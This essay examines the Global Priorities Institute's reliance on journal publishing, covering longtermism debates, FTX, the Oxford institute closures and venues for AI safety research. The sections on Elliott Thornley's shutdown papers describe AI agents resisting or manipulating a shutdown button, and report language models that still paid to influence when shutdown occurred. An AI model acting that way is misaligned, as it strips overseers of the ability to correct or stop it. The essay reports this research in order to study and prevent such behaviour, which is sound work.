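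Thorstad's paper in *Ethics* (2024) began as a working paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He argued that longtermists overlook how hard it is to keep risk low in every century, ignore other causes of extinction and neglect how populations change. One of his examples is an estimate that $250 billion spent on preventing biological catastrophes would save lives at a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life. When he added a total extinction risk of 20 per cent a century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

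GPI published Riley Harris's summary of the 2023 paper on its own website, and Thorstad became one of the editors of *Essays on Longtermism*. GPI's staff wrote four of the five key objections to longtermism that PhilPapers cites. People outside GPI wrote other objections, including Emma Curran's argument in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* about how to weigh many small claims against a few large ones.

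This supports the institute's claim to be testing ideas as well as promoting them. It is harder to say how much credit the journals deserve, since anyone could read Thorstad's arguments as working papers and at least some of the replies came on a forum. But a young philosopher can build a career by publishing objections in *Ethics*, which gives critics a reason to develop them carefully. MacAskill had complained about a preference for new positions, which would also have favoured critics at an institute whose founders had already made the case for longtermism.

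### Workshops, graduates and governments

GPI also held 20 academic workshops and two series of memorial lectures, named after Parfit and Atkinson. Its predoctoral programme in economics employed people who wanted research experience before starting a doctorate. GPI reported 14 placements, including two at Chicago, two at the London School of Economics (LSE) and others at Stanford, Berkeley and MIT. Economists would regard these as excellent results, but GPI did not say how many people had joined the programme or how many went on to study global priorities. Some participants might also have won these places without the programme.

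There is little sign of influence on governments, the other outcome Greaves had hoped for. GPI's closing account names no law, budget or official decision that its research changed. The closest item on its publication list is a 2024 submission by Bradford Saad and others to a United Nations report on governing AI. Several papers by its economists deal with policymakers, but as research subjects. Vivalt, for example, studied how policymakers update their beliefs in response to evidence. Influence on governments may take longer than seven years to appear, and it is hard to trace.

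### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022, three months after *What We Owe the Future* came out, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors and later went to prison for fraud. MacAskill had known him since 2012 and had advised his charitable fund. Anyone comparing longtermism's reputation in 2018 and 2025 therefore has to separate the effect of GPI's papers from the effect of the FTX scandal.

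The FTX scandal gave critics material. Torres's newsletter essay *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) begins its case with the link between MacAskill and Bankman-Fried. But Torres, a former supporter of effective altruism, had turned against it years before FTX collapsed, so the essay is evidence of how opponents use the scandal, not of how many people changed their minds because of it.

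Journals do not seem to have become less willing to publish on longtermism after FTX collapsed. Six of the 14 staff papers are dated 2024, more than in any other year. This is only weak evidence, because some of the six were already with editors before the collapse and Thorstad's attacked longtermist reasoning. Lecturers also continued to teach the subject. The strong longtermism paper was a core reading in the Princeton seminar in autumn 2023. FTX may have damaged effective altruism as a movement much more than longtermism as a topic in philosophy. If so, GPI's decision to leave "effective altruism" out of its name looks wise.

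### Two closures at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, belonged to the same faculty as GPI but paid much less attention to prestigious journals. The faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom blamed "administrative headwinds" and a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, and his colleague Anders Sandberg described "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The university called the closure a difficult decision but did not explain it. The hiring freeze came two years before FTX collapsed, so the collapse cannot have started this conflict.

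GPI received large grants for new fellows in 2020 and 2021, while FHI could not hire. The contrast fits Hutchinson's view that researchers who follow academic customs meet less resistance from academics. FHI's staff later admitted to serious missteps in communicating with the rest of the university. But two institutes are too few to show that journal papers made the difference, and GPI closed only 15 months after FHI.

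The Global Priorities Institute gave no reason for its closure. It said only that a community of interested researchers would continue many threads of its work.

Some of them have since moved to LSE. In October 2026, Weinberg (2026) reported in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* that LSE had received $5.3 million for a Global Priorities Research Group under Mogensen and Thomas. The money came from Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, so GPI's main funder was still supporting work in the area. The group has kept much of GPI's method. LSE's advertisement for two four-year posts, *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*, requires the researchers to spend at least 50 per cent of their time on the shared agenda, and applicants must show that they can publish in top journals or with leading academic presses. The main change is that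 the group will concentrate on the largest problems that advanced AI could cause.

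## Does the case for journals carry over to AI safety research?

Publishing in journals made sense for GPI if it had decades to have an effect, if the people it wanted to reach read journals, and if its questions would still matter when the papers came out. Moral philosophy meets these conditions fairly well, but AI safety, the study of how to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, meets them much less well. Expert review is still useful in AI safety, especially for philosophical work, but a wait of several years could make a paper worthless.

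### How machine learning researchers publish

Most people who build AI systems work in machine learning, where conferences matter more than journals. Researchers usually post a paper on a preprint site such as arXiv as soon as they finish it, so others can use it straight away. They also submit it to a large annual conference such as NeurIPS or ICLR, which reviews it within a few months. An accepted paper counts in hiring much as a journal article does in philosophy. AI companies also publish reports on their own websites, without outside referees.

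A philosopher who publishes only in philosophy journals will therefore miss many of the people who could use the work. But conferences don't suit all safety research. In *An Alignment Journal*, Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues complain that machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in what AI can do over long-term understanding, and that their reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated. Workshops sometimes attract good research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), but a workshop paper does little for a researcher's career.

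Many alignment researchers have posted their work on forums instead of publishing in journals. The founders of the Alignment Forum said in 2018 that two decades earlier they might have started a conference or a journal (quoted in Pablo, 2022, EA Forum). They chose a forum because they expected online review to be faster and more comprehensive.

### Thornley's shutdown papers

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who joined GPI in 2023, tried almost every kind of venue. Before turning to AI, he wrote mostly about the moral importance of future generations. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley asks how to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is hard because an agent can't achieve most goals once it is off, so it has a reason to disable the button.

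Thornley proves three theorems about this. Roughly, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to keep people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get them to press it. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later. The theorems hold only under certain conditions, so a safe agent must violate at least one of them. On a first look, Thornley found no condition where it was clear both that engineers could train a useful agent to violate it and that doing so would help.

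*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes that an agent should have preferences between courses of action that last equally long, but none between a shorter and a longer one. Making the agent indifferent to shutdown isn't enough, because a tiny advantage could lead it to interfere with the shutdown button, just as someone indifferent between tea and coffee will take the coffee if it comes with a free biscuit. But someone who can't decide between two very different careers may still be undecided after one employer adds £10 to the salary, and Thornley wants agents to lack a preference in this way. He proves that, under further conditions, an agent with the preferences he proposes ignores how its choices affect the chance of an early shutdown.

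In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a way to train this. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed the end of the run. Each agent played the same grid many times without being able to tell one run from another. In run *i*, a coin of value *c* earned a reward of λ<sup>*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*, where λ is a number between 0 and 1, *N* is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most coin value the agent could collect in a run of that length.

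Suppose λ is 0.9, runs can be short or long, and the agent chose the long length in its first two runs. In the third run, the formula multiplies the reward by 0.9 if the agent chooses long again and by about 1.11 if it chooses short. Since the agent can't tell which run it is in, it does best by choosing the length at random and then collecting as many coins as it can. The agents learned to do this, and needed only slightly more training than ordinary agents to collect coins well.

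A grid with a few coins is much simpler than an advanced AI system. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to language models. According to the paper's forum version, they gave four models a new test in which the models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. The models did so 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained with a conventional reward, but the training did not eliminate the behavior.

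### What each venue added

The table shows when Thornley posted his papers on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use. He posted the last one on the EA Forum instead. The dates and comment counts come from his profiles on the two forums, EJT and Thornley. The second paper sets out an early version of his solution.

| Paper | Forum post | Comments | Other venues |
|---|---|---:|---|
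| *The Shutdown Problem: An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists* | October 2023 | 22 | *Philosophical Studies*, 2024 |
| *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* | February 2024 | 33 | Working paper, 2024 |
| *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* | July 2024 | 11 | Technical AI Safety Conference and a machine learning journal, 2025 |
| *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* | September 2025 | 0 | GPI working paper, 2025 |

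The forums were the quickest way to get comments, but they were unreliable. Nobody on the EA Forum replied to the last post, possibly because it would take nearly an hour to read. Working papers and preprints gave other researchers a stable version to cite.

Publishing in *Philosophical Studies* gave Thornley a way to recruit philosophers. He tells them they are well placed to help because they have experience stating conditions on preferences and proving what follows from them. He expects machine learning engineers to do the training. Publication in a respected philosophy journal also makes it easier for young philosophers to take up such a topic without damaging their careers. The journal doesn't publish its referees' reports, so outsiders can't tell how much the reports improved the paper.

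People who work on such systems learned about the experiments at the Technical AI Safety Conference. In December 2025, 17 months after the forum post, Thornley and colleagues published them in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that puts its reviews online. This gave the work a credential that machine learning researchers recognise.

Other researchers have taken up the problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses the same three-part definition in a mathematical model of an AI assistant, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines six of Thornley's assumptions. This work didn't depend on journal publication, because Thornley's papers were free online, but the journals may have led more people to take the papers seriously.

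GPI can't take all the credit for Thornley's research, since the Center for AI Safety's *Elliott Thornley* page lists an early version of the theorems among the research from his 2023 fellowship there. But GPI employed him while he developed a solution and started testing it with people from machine learning. He has since moved to MIT. His work is a good example of what Hutchinson hoped a university post would make possible.

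### A report without a journal

"Taking AI Welfare Seriously" reached its readers without being published in a journal. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) lists it as a 2024 working paper by ten authors, including Patrick Butlin of GPI and David Chalmers, one of the best-known philosophers of mind. They argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious or have morally important forms of agency in the near future, and that AI companies should start assessing their systems for signs of either.

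In April 2025, within six months of the report's publication, the AI company Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its models and cited the report. That August it allowed some of its Claude models to end persistently abusive conversations. However, Anthropic was already interested in the subject, having supported an early project behind the report and hired one of its authors, Kyle Fish. The report may therefore have done more to justify the programme than to cause it.

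Few journals would have published the report that quickly. But as with the working paper on strong longtermism, the authors' academic reputations probably helped it get attention.

### Should alignment researchers write for academics?

David Krueger, a machine learning academic, started a long argument about this on LessWrong. In *Publish or perish*, he describes urging alignment researchers outside academia to publish at machine learning venues. They told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. He replied that they were missing people they didn't know, some of whom might have valuable expertise. When they said nobody had the time or motivation, he concluded that their funding should depend on producing work that outsiders could follow. He also suggested, cynically by his own account, that staying out of academia protects researchers from more skilled competitors.

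David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, supported him in the comments. He called publication a public good because the author does the work while others get most of the benefit, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. He also thought forum work could easily be mistaken for progress when referees would have "quickly demolished" it for repeating research the author had never heard of. Another commenter had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning. Some assumed there was a reason they had never heard of the author, while others couldn't connect the argument to code or mathematics well enough to judge whether it was wrong.

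One commenter, who had worked full-time on alignment for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper, disagreed. The commenter thought that preparing conference papers would cut real research by half or more for some projects, particularly if it changed what people chose to work on. The commenter also expected safety researchers in computer science departments to pass on the good ideas anyway. The commenter had reached neuroscientists by reading their papers and talking to them, and they sometimes said that only the referees and their close collaborators had read a paper as closely. Manheim replied that few people are so proactive, and that newcomers with neither a doctorate nor a publication record struggle to be taken seriously.

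The two disagreed less than this suggests. Manheim recommended starting with a preprint, which has many of the same benefits without the burden of peer review. He had rewritten two pieces of forum work as preprints and thought the results clearly worth the considerable effort. His recommendation seems right, because most of his argument is about writing clearly and knowing the earlier literature, which an author can do without a journal. But a preprint may never get a careful reading from an expert.

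### A new journal for alignment

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are trying to provide such readings through the Alignment Journal, which they announced in early 2026. It is for theoretical and conceptual research that needs closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but that machine learning conferences are likely to reject. In their first announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, they blamed the shortage of good reviews on poor incentives for reviewers. They hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

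Riedel and colleagues, who include David Reinstein of The Unjournal, plan to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 a paper. In one possible scheme, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, and another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered after three weeks, would earn $600. One reviewer also writes a public summary of each accepted paper, covering its weaknesses and who should read it. The organisers tried smaller payments for the proceedings of a 2025 conference. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies.

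The journal's editors require a preprint before they review a paper, so readers can use the work during review. This removes much of the usual objection to delay. According to *The Alignment Journal*, the journal has eight senior editors, and philanthropic donors are funding its first year. It began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, so it is too early to say whether paid review will be both fast and good.

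The new journal may not suit much of GPI's kind of philosophy. Its editors welcome decision theory and moral philosophy, so Thornley's theorems would probably fit, but the editors are unlikely to review work on the ethics or governance of AI. When a commenter asked about very speculative philosophy, one of the organisers replied that publishing in fields with less objective standards was risky for a new technical journal, because "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us".

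### How much time is left

If AI that could replace the best human AI researchers arrived within two years, many papers on AI safety would come too late. A philosopher who started a paper today and took a year to write it, which Greaves considered normal, would have at most a year left for peer review. A journal might well publish the paper after the events it was meant to influence.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance each year that a question stops mattering, because AI answers it or events overtake it. A paper that comes out after a month has a 94 per cent chance of still being useful. That chance falls to 50 per cent after a year and 3 per cent after five years, which is roughly how long GPI's paper on the parliamentary model took. If the yearly chance of the question ceasing to matter were 10 per cent instead, a paper that came out after five years would still have a 59 per cent chance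 of being useful.

Nobody knows which of these rates is closer to the truth, or whether there are two years left or twenty. A researcher can release a preprint immediately and still submit the paper to a journal. This avoids most of the delay if AI progress is fast and loses little if it is slow.

MacAskill now expects advanced AI much sooner than he once did. His 2019 forum post questioned whether we live at an unusually influential time. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he took "quite seriously" the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. Since 2017 he had informally compared predictions that assume broad historical trends will continue with predictions based on what is driving change in a particular case. He thought the second kind had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI.

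By then he worked at the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy, which studies how to prepare for very rapid progress in AI. One of his reasons was the influence of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI. MacAskill had attended seminars on it in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustratingly speculative, but admitted he had been "proved wrong" about its impact. He also thought that this messy, big-picture research suited a philosopher. These reasons concerned AI and where he could be most useful, and were not a rejection of journals.

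The evidence about AI changed a great deal while the academic debate about MacAskill's 2019 post was slowly reaching print. But the philosophical question of how to judge whether one's own time is special is still worth discussing.

### Checking proofs and checking arguments

Mathematicians have shown how quickly people can check research without a journal. In November 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao posted a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a well-known problem in combinatorics. Within a month, and before any journal had published the paper, Tao and a group of volunteers had translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

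This works because a proof's conclusion either follows from its assumptions or doesn't, and a single wrong sign can break it. Most conceptual arguments don't fail so clearly. Anyone can check the algebra in Thorstad's argument about extinction risk in a few minutes, but critics dispute whether the risk will stay high for centuries, and no computer program can settle that from the text of the paper.

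Thornley's work contains both kinds of claim. A computer could check that his theorems follow from their conditions, but the proofs don't show whether a future AI system will meet those conditions. For example, the first theorem requires that an agent's preference between two options never depends on what else is available, and that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices. Experiments can test whether existing systems meet these conditions, but people still have to judge how far the results apply to more capable ones. Expert reviewers can help with that judgement, and can do so after the preprint is online.
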